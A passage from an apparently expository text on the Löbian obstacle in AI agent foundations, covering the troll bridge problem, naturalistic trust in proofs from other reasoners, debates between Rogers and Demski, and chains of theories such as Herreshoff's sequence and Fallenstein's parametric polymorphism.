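T therefore proves that crossing leads to −10. If T also proved that crossing leads to +10, the agent would cross and T would be inconsistent. Since T is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent stays.

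The chicken rule does not help here because T does not prove ¬C. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. Since T cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove that the agent stays. But the agent could cross only if T were inconsistent, so T proves that crossing leads to disaster.

Comparing the lengths of proofs makes the problem worse. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat presents a version with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5, and also considers an agent that searches for proofs only up to a length limit. The length of the proof that crossing leads to the bad result grows roughly with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that crossing leads to the good result must be longer than the limit, since the agent would otherwise find it and cross. Garrabrant's conjecture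 therefore gives the wrong answer.

An agent that collects all provable implications also stays if it breaks ties in favor of crossing. If it breaks ties in favor of staying, it would stay even if T were inconsistent, because T would then prove the best payoff for both actions. T can therefore prove that if the agent crosses, T is consistent, so the agent crosses safely. Critics doubted the example because the result depends on such details of the agent's code. Demski replied that the troll could adapt its rule to the agent, for instance by also destroying the bridge if the agent crosses by default, and that a designer has no general way to choose safe settings in advance.

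An intervention avoids the derivation because it changes whether the agent crosses but not whether T is consistent. If the agent gives probability p to T being inconsistent, crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, so the agent should cross whenever p is below one half. This works for the troll bridge because it seems clear that crossing a bridge has no effect on arithmetic, but the agent still needs a general account of what its action can affect.

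### Whether the refusal is reasonable

Eisenstat regards the agent's prediction as a mistake. The derivation goes from the crossing back to its cause, a successful proof search, and from there to the inconsistency of T. Eisenstat calls this reasoning logically valid but causally backwards. We might be unsure what would happen if the agent crossed, but it is strange for the agent to be certain of the less plausible result.

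Demski agrees that the prediction is wrong, but accepts that an agent that acts only on proof will not cross. The agent cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent becomes certain of disaster, as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

Demski compares this with a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks, "Only poor players make moves like that, and a poor player would spoil the rest, so I had better not." When questioned, Demski conceded that a bad move can be good evidence that more mistakes will follow. The reasoning is still objectionable when it is circular, so that the move looks bad only because the player would play badly after it, and the player expects that only because the move looks bad.

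Some participants in the discussion defended the agent, arguing that it describes itself correctly, since an observer who saw an agent with this code start to cross should conclude that T is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent requires certainty about something that cannot be certain, so it does not cross. According to Demski, some supporters of proof-based choice even accept that in this case the agent can control whether its theory is consistent.

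Another participant suggested that the implication is right for an observer predicting the agent but wrong for the agent when it decides. That seems the best way to separate prediction from decision. The implication is true, and refusing to cross is reasonable for an agent that accepts nothing short of proof. But the implication does not show that crossing would cause harm, and this defence of refusing fails for an agent willing to take a small risk.

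### Agents that use conditional probabilities

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility given that it takes that action. Demski shows that such an agent can refuse to cross even if it thinks T is very probably consistent.

Conditional probabilities are undefined for an action with probability 0, so the agent needs a version of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if crossing has probability 0. Otherwise it compares the conditional expected utilities of crossing and staying, and crosses only if crossing has the higher one. It gives probability 1 to whatever T proves and 0 to whatever T refutes. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability 0.

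Suppose T proves C → −10 and the agent crosses. Crossing then looks worse than staying, so the agent must have crossed because of the rule for probability 0, and the troll destroys the bridge. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □(C → −10) → (C → −10). By Löb's theorem, T proves C → −10, and the agent stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters. If the bridge's destruction meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross for a possible gain of 10, because it is certain that crossing would bring the loss. This refusal is a clearer error than the proof-based agent's, since an agent that uses probabilities is supposed to weigh risks.

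Evidential decision theory has a similar difficulty with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless in this case, but it is evidence of having the lesion. One reply is that the agent can notice its urge to smoke and take that evidence into account before it decides, so that the decision itself gives no further evidence. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, discusses this reply and finds that it fails if the correlation is perfect. It seems to fail on the troll bridge for the same reason, because Löb's theorem makes the link between crossing and disaster certain.

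Forcing the agent to cross at random occasionally does not solve the problem either. The troll can treat random exploration as another bad reason to cross, and a similar derivation works. According to Demski, an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, could cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it initially expects a good result.

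In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for a middle ground between the causal and evidential approaches. Demski argues that someone can make a sure profit by betting against an agent whose estimates of what its actions would bring about differ from its conditional expectations. The two should therefore agree in actual situations, but the agent should not calculate one from the other.

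Suppose the agent estimates separately that crossing would yield 10. A hypothetical proof of C → −10 would lower its conditional expectation for crossing, but not this separate estimate, so the agent would still cross and get 10. T then no longer proves □(C → −10) → (C → −10), and Löb's theorem does not apply. With no proof of disaster, the conditional expectation can also be 10, matching the separate estimate. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that learns such estimates. These estimates would have to match the conditional expectations wherever the agent gets good feedback, but still be able to differ from what the agent has proved.

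## A theorem prover observed in the world: whether a physical event can stand in for a proof

The car and the agent at the bridge reason about their own future actions, but Löb's theorem also affects an agent that only wants to learn from another reasoner's work. Suppose an agent that reasons in T comes across a machine displaying "Proven: φ", where φ is a lemma of arithmetic that the agent could use. The agent has studied the machine and knows that it displays a sentence only after finding a proof of it in T. The agent still cannot infer φ from this knowledge using the axioms of T, even though it seems obvious that it should accept φ.

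### From the display to the lemma

If the agent takes its observation and the machine's design as premises, it can prove these lines:

1. The display shows φ, from observation.
2. If the display shows φ, the machine has found a proof of φ in T, from the machine's design.
3. □φ, from lines 1 and 2.

To get from □φ to φ, the agent needs □φ → φ, an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, any proof of this instance yields a proof of φ, so the agent would have to prove φ itself to use the machine's result.

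An agent has naturalistic trust if it gives a proof reported by a physical device the same weight as a proof found in its own reasoning. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an online post from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, describes this trust as something one would expect of any rational agent, but the agent in front of the display lacks it.

If the machine prints its proof, the agent can check it and so prove φ itself. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) points out that this is odd. Weaver's agent builds an assistant to prove theorems and programs it to reason in the agent's own theory. The agent already knows that the check will succeed, but it must still complete the check before it can act.

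Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so the assistant still saves work. But some proofs are too long to read. Weaver describes a case, involving no other machine, where the agent has a short proof that a certain procedure would produce a proof of φ, but the proof of φ itself would be astronomically long. The agent knows that it could prove φ but still cannot use φ.

The agent's own memory raises the same difficulty. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* imagined a program on a laptop that proves X, writes "a proof of X exists" to the hard drive, shuts down, and finds the note when it restarts. The reader asked whether the note is the program's own reasoning or somebody else's. Like the display, the note gives the program □X and not X, because it records only that a proof exists. Someone else could also have written the note, and could have written "2 + 2 = 5" instead.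 An agent has to trust its past self if it keeps only its conclusions and not the proofs, which it could check again.

### A looser licence to act

The agent may not need φ itself. Suppose it wants φ only in order to show that some action is safe, and its criterion of action requires a proof of safety. Weaver suggests relaxing the criterion, so that the agent may also act if it has proved that the action's safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. Let S be "the action is safe", and suppose the agent can prove φ → S. It then proves:

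1. φ → S, by its own reasoning.
2. □(φ → S), from line 1 by D1.
3. □φ → □S, from line 2 by D2.
4. □φ, from the display.
5. □S, from lines 3 and 4.

Line 5 is enough for the agent to act. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because Weaver has changed the criterion for action and left T as it was. The change is also safe if T is sound. If T proves □S, then □S is true, which means that T proves S, so S is true as well. The same argument works for any number of boxes.

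Weaver shows that the relaxed criterion still rejects some statements that seem to justify acting. One is the statement that T proves every instance of a claim about all numbers. An example of such a claim is that the lamp never lights on the machine that tests each number to see whether it codes a contradiction in T. The agent can prove that, for every n, T proves that test n ends in "no". If n does not code a contradiction, T can verify this by a finite check, and if it does, T proves everything. But a consistent T does not prove that every test ends in "no", and a sound T does not prove that this general claim is provable. The agent therefore cannot act on the general claim, even though it knows that each instance is provable.

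Weaver uses this argument to answer Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's question of whether some theory could always infer a general claim from "every instance is provable." A consistent theory that includes arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list cannot, because this inference would let it prove its own consistency.

The other troublesome statement has the form "φ or □φ". If φ is true, the agent may act. If φ is provable, then it is true, so the agent may act in that case too. But the agent may be unable to prove any of φ, □φ, □□φ and so on. Gödel's sentence G is an example. T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so "G or □G" amounts to "¬□G or □G", a tautology. A sound T proves neither G nor □G. An agent that accepted every statement of the form "φ or □φ" as grounds for φ would therefore accept G, and with it the consistency of T.

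Weaver shows that telling the agent to ignore the boxes can turn true statements into false ones. T proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated inside T (if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent). Without the outer boxes, this becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which means that T is inconsistent. Weaver's solution is a new logic with a separate symbol for what a reasoner is entitled to assert.

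### The thesis advisor

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes another gap in the relaxed criterion. Suppose the machine also relaxes its standard and displays φ if it has proved φ, or □φ, or □□φ, and so on. When φ appears, the agent can prove that, for some number n, φ with n boxes in front of it is true. But the agent does not know n, and its criterion requires a proof of φ with a specific number of boxes in front. It therefore cannot use the result unless the machine displays n next to φ, even though both apply the same standard.

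The post then uses a parable to suggest that the agent is right to hold back. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and you ask for the proof. She learned the theorem from her thesis advisor, whom she has studied carefully. The advisor reasons in the same system and asserts only what she has proved. When you ask how the advisor proved it, it turns out that she heard it from her own advisor. The world of the parable has no beginning, and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each accepted the theorem because the one before had proved it. The mathematician is untroubled, since by her standards infinitely many people have proved the theorem, each in a slightly different way.

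This is the button paradox reversed in time. Each mathematician leaves the proving to the previous one, as each agent leaves pressing the button to the next.

In a sound theory, Löb's theorem rules out the chain. A mathematician can accept a theorem on another's word only if the other reasons in a weaker theory. The post conjectures that such a chain of ever weaker theories must end, and the last person in it proved the theorem directly. The number on the display also forces the chain to end. A machine that accepts φ because it saw another machine display φ with the number 1,584 has to display at least 1,585. If it displays 1,585, following the chain back leads to an actual proof within 1,585 steps. The theories need not get weaker, since a sound T proves □φ exactly when it proves φ. The post concludes that any satisfactory solution to the Löbian obstacle must contain something that decreases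 along the chain and cannot decrease forever.

The post answers an obvious objection, expected from Yudkowsky, that the real world has no infinite chains of advisors. It replies that standard mathematics can describe such chains, and T can carry out that mathematics. If T's rules allowed everyone in the chain to accept the theorem, someone could turn the story into a formal proof of 0 = 1 in T. The same happens to a theory with an axiom asserting its own soundness. The infinite world is a way of finding the contradiction, which would be just as real for an agent in a finite world.

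A reader proposed a different remedy, in which the first advisor proves everything directly and each later one trusts her predecessor by axiom. This works for a chain with a known beginning. But a self-improving agent has to trust its successors, and it may want no limit on their number.

### Sensors in a partly known world

The agent in front of the display learns by looking, which the simplest model of a parent and its successor does not allow for. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper extends that model to agents that have sensors and know their environments only in part. The axioms of T then limit the starting state to a range of possibilities instead of fixing it completely, and each sensor reading narrows the range.

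A successor's criterion of action can take this into account by including the reading. Let o be the sentence "A0's sensor gives this reading". After the reading, A0 performs b only if it has proved

(o and b̄) → G

in T. Suppose the goal is for a pump to run. The pump's switch may be wired so that up turns it on or so that down does, and a light shows which. If the light is green, A0 can prove "the light is green and A0 moves the switch up → the pump runs". It doesn't need to know in advance which way the switch is wired.

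The parent A1 cannot see the light, because A0 does not yet exist. When there are too many possible readings to work through one by one, A1 needs the general premise

□((o and b̄) → G) → ((o and b̄) → G)

for every reading o and every action b. These are again instances of the soundness schema, so the Löbian obstacle remains. Sensors make it harder to avoid, since A1 can no longer predict what A0 will do by tracing its program once.

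The agent reads the display through a sensor, as it does the rest of its environment. Before looking, it can prove "if the display shows φ, then □φ". Seeing φ on the display establishes the antecedent. The agent can learn from a reading which possible world it is in, but φ has the same truth value in all of them, so the agent learns only what the machine has computed.

### How certain a proof about the world can be

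All of this assumes that the agent can be certain of what it sees and of how the machine works. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) calls such certainty an illusion. An agent that draws conclusions about future observations must start with assumptions about how probable various observations are. Even if it only counts how often an observation followed an action, it assumes that its memory of the counts is intact, and the physical world can corrupt the memory of any agent inside it. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, Hibbard argues, an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He exempts proofs in pure mathematics, which do not depend on observations.

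Suppose a fault makes the machine display "3 × 5 = 16". The agent's axioms state that the machine works, so the agent proves □(3 × 5 = 16). It can also prove that 3 × 5 is not 16, so it concludes that T is inconsistent. The sensible conclusion is that the machine is broken, but the agent's axioms rule that out. An agent with complete naturalistic trust would do worse, because it would accept that 3 × 5 = 16.

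Some readers of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* thought that doubt could solve the whole problem. One argued that an ideal reasoner should treat its own results as less than certain, just as it treats other people's, which would give both kinds of proof equal standing. Another suggested attaching a probability to every statement accepted from outside, so that trust weakens over a long chain and somebody eventually has to check the proof. The chain of advisors would then have a decreasing quantity, the probability that a result contains no error. If each link is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, that probability is slightly below one half after 69 links.

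Hibbard is right that a conclusion about the world cannot be more certain than the premises behind it, but this does not make proof and statistics equally reliable. A statistical estimate also depends on assumptions, and it adds sampling error, whereas a proof adds only the risk of a hardware error in carrying it out. An agent that reasons by proof is therefore no less reliable than one that reasons statistically from the same doubtful premises, though it may reach far fewer conclusions. Hibbard raises that limitation too, and points out that AI advanced when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

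Fallenstein and Soares defend logic on the grounds that it suits source code better than the physical world. This fits a reply, in the discussion of the thesis-advisor parable, that an agent would use logic to work out what another agent's code does and probability to connect the result to the physical world, where the processor is imperfect and the agent may be mistaken about the code. In the case of the display, the agent might be 99.9% sure that the machine runs the program it seems to run. Assuming it does, □φ follows with certainty.

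That still leaves the step from □φ to φ, which better hardware would not help with. Hibbard's objection therefore identifies a second source of doubt about the machine's report without removing the first. According to the same reply, the logical problem might disappear for an agent that reasons with probabilities throughout, but there is no strong reason to expect this.

Hibbard also proposes a way around the logical problem. Lloyd's calculation of information capacity implies that the universe can have at most about 2^(10^124) states over the next trillion years, so an agent that reasons about its goals needs no theory of infinitely many numbers. In a theory whose variables range over a finite set, "for every x" abbreviates a list of claims joined by "and", one for each member of the set, and "there is an x" abbreviates a list joined by "or". With these lists written out, ordinary calculation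 shows whether a sentence is true or false. Such a theory is consistent and settles every question in its language. It has code numbers for only finitely many proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency, and Hibbard found no counterpart to Gödel's theorem for it.

This helps a parent less than it seems to, because A1 needs a premise that covers whatever A0 might prove. Hibbard notes that an agent can produce a proof without holding all of it in memory, so some of A0's proofs may have no code number, and the premise cannot cover them. For the proofs that do have numbers, the theory settles every instance of the premise, but no one could list all 2^(10^124) instances. Hibbard expects agents to use equations and procedures as shortcuts, and accepts that an agent with limited resources may then fail to find some proofs.

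The ordinary theory T already proves the soundness schema for proofs of limited length, although it cannot prove the schema in general. The obvious way to prove the limited version is to check every text up to the limit, which may make the proof far too long to use. An agent in front of the display would finish sooner by reading the machine's proof.

### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

Morgan Rogers (2021) gives the most radical answer in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, which is that there was never an obstacle. Rogers starts by observing that the symbols of a formal logic have no meaning of their own. An agent needs a map that connects them to things in its environment, and soundness is a property of that map together with the rules of proof. If a chess program's rules leave out castling, its deductions may all be valid, but some of its conclusions about the game will be false.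 No proof inside the logic could have prevented this, even without Löb's theorem.

Rogers concludes that an agent is in the same position with its own proofs as with anyone else's. It acts on its conclusions without being able to prove that they fit the world, so it must already believe, outside the logic, that its reasoning is sound. Given that belief, once the agent learns that φ has a proof, it can expect φ to be true, whether the proof came from its own search, a subordinate or a machine with a display. Like people, the agent would hold the belief with less than certainty, test it against experience and revise it after a failure. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, in which people reason about the future even though logic alone cannot justify expecting past patterns to continue.

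Abram Demski replied that this only moves the problem up one level in the tower of theories. An agent that reasons in the original logic, L, and also believes that L is sound is in effect using a stronger system, L′. It can now trust agents that use L, but it has no belief that L′ is sound, so it still does not trust itself or a copy of itself.

Rogers had argued that the belief that L is sound must stay outside the logic because adding it as an axiom would cause an inconsistency. Demski pointed out that this happens only if the axiom also asserts that the enlarged system is sound. The axiom "L is sound" is harmless if L really is sound. Rogers accepted the correction but denied that it mattered. If A builds B to produce proofs in L, A needs to believe only that L is sound, whatever else B believes. B could even reason in an inconsistent system, as long as it handed over only valid proofs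 in L.

Demski kept asking what the agent would do differently. Rogers had written that the agent's reasoning does not change. Demski argued that, if so, it is the agent from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper with an extra belief it does not use, and all the paper's results still apply to it. Rogers answered that such beliefs are usually implicit. A chess robot's program does not contain the statement that its rules of chess are the correct ones, and the robot never uses that statement to choose a move.

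Demski took this as a distinction between what an agent acts on and what it would endorse if asked. An agent can act on L without endorsing L, just as a cyclist can ride without being able to explain how. But Demski would describe the obstacle in the same way, because a proof-based agent acts on a logic and can endorse only weaker ones.

By this point Rogers and Demski disagreed about what "trust" means. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the mathematics of the 2013 paper, but objected to a definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself. Rogers thought a better definition would leave no problem to solve. For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to hand it an important task. The agents in the paper are unwilling to do this, and on Demski's view the fault is in the agents, not the definition. If A and B may both act only on proofs in L, then A needs a proof in L that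 building B is a good idea, and it has none. Rogers regarded whether B would act well on its proofs as a separate problem.

The exchange ended without the formal design that Demski had asked for, though Rogers planned to present the idea more formally in another post. Demski later returned to the thread and conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, adding that the original paper had described the obstacle only as one that Löb's theorem naively seems to present. Demski still did not claim to understand the proposal.

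Rogers's argument does work for the display. A designer can build an agent that accepts φ whenever it has proved □φ. This rule applies only after a proof, and it is weaker than the implication □φ → φ. If T is sound, the rule never yields anything that T could not have proved, because □φ is then true whenever T proves it. Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from following such a rule, and many people who rely on a calculator or a colleague follow a similar one.

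The rule does not help a parent. A1 has proved only "if A0 performs b, then b̄ → G is provable", not □(b̄ → G) for any particular action. The rule applies only to proved statements, so A1 cannot apply it to the second half of that "if". To approve A0, the parent must reason about proofs that do not yet exist, so it needs the implication. Demski is right that Rogers never explains where the agent would get it.

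An agent could also use the belief in soundness directly when deciding whether to build a successor or wait. It then faces the problem of the button, which it may never press if it and its later selves all trust the next one's conclusions. Testing the belief against experience would not reveal the error, because no finite number of observations can refute the claim that the button will eventually be pressed. The agent could avoid this by applying its belief only to proofs in L and giving its successor no such belief, but it would then be trusting a successor weaker than itself.

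### What a device can infer about its own universe

Rogers's agent has to test its beliefs by observing a world that contains it. The physicist David Wolpert studied the limits of such observation in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His results apply to any device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of physics are.

The definition needs only a set of possible histories of the universe. In each history, the device has a setting, which can include the question someone has asked it, and it answers "yes" or "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setting such that, in every possible history where the device has that setting, it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

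No device can infer everything, because no device can infer its own answer. Suppose a device is asked whether its answer will be "no". It will be wrong whatever its setting, because answering "yes" makes "no" the correct answer, and answering "no" makes "yes" the correct answer.

Two devices cannot both infer each other's answers either, provided that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. If they could, the first would have a setting with which it always gives the same answer as the second, and the second would have a setting with which it always gives the opposite answer to the first. In a history where both devices have these settings, their answers would have to be both the same and different.

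These arguments resemble Gödel's in their use of self-reference, but they do not depend on Löb's theorem. They involve no axioms, proofs or arithmetic, so an agent cannot avoid them by choosing a different logic. They also hold in a universe with only a few possible histories, where Hibbard's finite theories could settle every question. They rule out correct prediction, whereas Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, even when all those proofs are correct.

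Wolpert's limits allow the agent to learn what the theorem prover has found. One device can infer another's answers as long as the second cannot also infer the first's, and the prover does not have to predict the agent. The agent can therefore read the display correctly every time and still learn only □φ.

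## Chains of theories in which each trusts the next

An agent can infer φ from □φ if the proof is in a theory weaker than its own. The tower T₇, T₆, T₅ and so on supplies such theories, but it ends at T₀. A designer could remove the end by numbering the theories the other way, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. Here one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema, or a useful part of it. An agent that reasons in Tₙ would then build a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

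The self-trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for in 2013 can be divided into four aims:

- The agent can approve successors of its own design without end.
- Its successors can prove as much as it can.
- It can rely on a proof in its own theory wherever it finds one, including on a machine's display.
- Its trust never leads it to believe something false, so it doesn't put off pressing the button forever.

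### The simplest endless chain

Let Tₙ consist of Peano Arithmetic (PA) and every sentence of the form □ₙ₊₁φ → φ. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result of Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. However, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent.

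To see why, let K be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent". The theory PA + K proves each of these lines:

1. Some theory Tₙ is consistent, from K.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, from the instance of its soundness schema for ⊥.
3. Tₙ proves K, from line 2.
4. PA + K is consistent, because the consistent theory Tₙ proves all its axioms.

So PA + K proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes K, which means it proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Since the theorems of PA are true, all the theories in the sequence are in fact inconsistent.

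The argument uses only the consistency part of the soundness schema. But line 2 is about an arbitrary n, so PA has to prove the single statement that every Tₙ trusts the next theory. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A computer can list an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one consistent, but it cannot list an endless sequence of consistent theories if PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

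The same attempt fails with truth in place of provability. In Tarski's hierarchy, each truth predicate applies only to sentences that use lower ones. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers reversing the hierarchy, so that each predicate applies to sentences that use higher ones. This resembles Yablo's paradox, in which each person in an endless queue says that everyone behind them is speaking falsely. The reversed hierarchy would prove the soundness claims of the simple chain, so it is inconsistent too.

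### Herreshoff's sequence

Herreshoff made each theory's trust depend on a condition that PA can check for any particular number but cannot prove for all numbers. Let ψ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ now consists of PA and every sentence of the form

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

If ZF is consistent, every ψ(n) is true. PA can prove any one of them by a finite check of n, so Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. A parent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. Line 2 of the argument against the simple chain therefore no longer follows.

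The consistency proof uses a technique that the logician Albert Visser had found earlier, according to Łełyk and Walsh. It starts inside ZF, with the supposition that ZF is inconsistent:

1. Some smallest number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so ψ(n) is false.
2. PA refutes ψ(n), so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect, and Tₙ proves only what PA proves.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA with the soundness schema for PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds another level, and so on up to T₀.
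4. ZF proves that every theory in such a finite tower is consistent, so T₀ is consistent.

ZF thus proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it was, because the proof of a contradiction can be checked in ZF. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories. For example, if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

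These theories nevertheless prove something false. Let Z be the sentence "ZF is consistent", or "ψ(n) holds for every n", and let K′ be "at least one theory in the sequence does not refute Z". The theory PA + Z + K′ proves each of these lines:

1. For some n, Tₙ + Z is consistent, from K′.
2. Tₙ proves ψ(n), because Z implies that a check of n would succeed.
3. Tₙ proves □ₙ₊₁¬Z → ¬Z, from line 2 and the axioms of Tₙ.
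4. Tₙ + Z proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not refute Z, from line 3.
5. Tₙ + Z proves K′, from line 4.
6. PA + Z + K′ is consistent, from lines 1 and 5.

By Gödel's theorem, PA + Z + K′ is inconsistent. PA + Z therefore proves that every theory in the sequence refutes Z, and in particular proves □₁¬Z. T₀ trusts T₁, so T₀ + Z proves ¬Z, and hence T₀ alone proves ¬Z. The same reasoning applies to every later theory.

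An agent that uses this sequence can check any particular number and find that it does not encode a contradiction in ZF, but it believes that some number does. If the machine with the lamp tested for contradictions in ZF, the agent would expect the lamp to light eventually. Using a different condition would only change which false belief the agent holds. If ψ(n) holds for every n and a computer can check each case, the agent concludes by the same derivation that ψ(n) fails for some n.

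Yudkowsky showed that these agents all wait when given the button. Each agent falsely believes that ψ(m) will fail at some later step m. This belief makes waiting look safe because it supplies the missing base case. An agent at step m would reason in PA alone, whose theorems are true, so it would either press the button or be right that a later agent will. But if ZF is consistent, no such step exists.

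### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids the false belief by using one theory with an unknown number in it. Programmers use the same term for code that works in the same way on every type of data. The theory, T_κ, consists of PA, a new symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and an axiom for each sentence φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1])

The box means provability in T_κ itself, and φ[κ−1] is the sentence φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, if T_κ proves "the pump runs for κ hours", the axiom lets it also prove that if κ is above zero, the pump runs for κ − 1 hours.

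Induction on κ shows that the theory is sound. If κ is 0, the axioms are true because their if-clauses are false. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem is true when κ is n. If φ is a theorem, φ[κ−1] is therefore true when κ is n + 1, because it then means the same as φ does when κ is n. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and hence for every value of κ.

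T_κ does not prove its own consistency. When φ is ⊥, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → ¬□⊥, but T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, since its axioms are also true when κ = 0.

To use this theory, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ, such as "the world is safe for the next κ steps". Suppose a parent wants to build a successor with the same theory, which will act one step later and must prove that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from then. The parent can argue as follows in T_κ:

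1. If κ = 0, the goal is met, because there are no steps in which the world could be unsafe.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof that the world will be safe for κ steps from its turn.
3. By the axiom, the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps from the successor's turn.
4. The world is safe during the present step, from facts about the environment.
5. The world is therefore safe for the next κ steps.

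The successor can use the same argument to approve a successor of its own, so the design tiles indefinitely without the theory getting weaker. Since the theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ, an outside observer can replace κ in line 5 with any number. If each agent in the series finds such a proof, the world is safe forever.

The agent itself cannot reach that conclusion. It treats κ as a definite number it never learns, and surviving a thousand steps gives it no proof that κ is more than a thousand. As far as it can tell, its successors' reasoning may become unreliable after κ steps. This does not stop it from building them, because its goal does not extend beyond step κ.

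For the button, a suitable goal is "someone presses the button now or within the next κ steps". The agent can prove that waiting meets this goal if κ is above 0, but if κ is 0, only pressing now meets it. The agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it presses immediately. The same uncertainty can prevent it from acting at all. If the button is out of reach and the agent must first build a longer arm, no plan succeeds when κ is 0, so the agent cannot prove that any plan meets the goal.

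A transfinite variant gives the agent more time by letting κ range over ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, but its length need not be fixed at the start. An agent that counts down from ω + 5 reaches ω in five steps, and must then choose a finite number, which can be as large as it likes. The variant can therefore express a goal such as "get the button pressed by a deadline that you may choose a few steps from now". The agent could use those steps to find out how long the arm will take to build. The agent still cannot pursue a goal for which nobody ever has to choose a deadline.

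The extension to ordinals is easy to get wrong. One published attempt failed because its proof subtracted 1 from κ, and ω has no ordinal immediately before it. Another variant left κ out of the goal and gave the agent a device to confirm that κ was larger than any number the agent asked about. That agent could approve successors whatever its goal was, but it also put off pressing the button forever.

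### A chain of sound theories

Fallenstein's other solution keeps Herreshoff's condition but reduces what each theory assumes about the next. Let ψ(n) now refer to ZFC instead of ZF. Tₙ consists of PA and the single axiom

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

Fallenstein uses nearly the same argument as for Herreshoff's sequence to show that these theories are consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, T₀ would be the top of a finite tower in which each theory asserts only that the one below it is consistent. The theories are also sound, because the one axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true.

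The derivation of ¬Z fails for this sequence because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only about claims of the form "for every time t, a checkable condition holds", which a finite calculation would refute if they were false. The derivation needs Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁ about the claim that some number encodes a contradiction, which no finite check could refute. An agent that uses this sequence therefore has no false belief about ZFC. It can approve its successor, but it cannot prove in PA that all later agents will be able to approve theirs.

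The sequence can also be defined without set theory. Fallenstein describes a version in which ψ(n) is "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T₀", where T₀ is the first theory in the sequence. If T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to a theory in the ordinary tower that starts with PA and repeatedly adds "the previous theory is consistent". Anyone who believes that every theory in that tower is consistent can therefore accept the whole sequence.

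### Discounted utility as a claim about every time

An agent that compares plans by their total rewards can use this limited trust if it discounts later rewards. Let rA(t) and rB(t) be the rewards from plans A and B at step t, each between 0 and 1, and let γ(t) be the weight of step t. The weights have a finite sum, c. The agent wants to prove

Σ γ(t) · rA(t) ≥ Σ γ(t) · rB(t)

where both sums run over all future steps. A computer cannot add up infinitely many rewards, but Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with the claim that for every pair of times s and u,

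Σ(t ≤ s) γ(t) · rA(t) + Σ(t > s) γ(t) ≥ Σ(t ≤ u) γ(t) · rB(t)

The second sum on the left is the most A could earn after time s. If A's total is at least B's, the inequality holds for all s and u, because its left side is never below A's total and its right side is never above B's. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds for all s and u. As s and u grow, the second sum on the left shrinks to zero and the other two sums approach the plans' totals, so A's total is at least B's.

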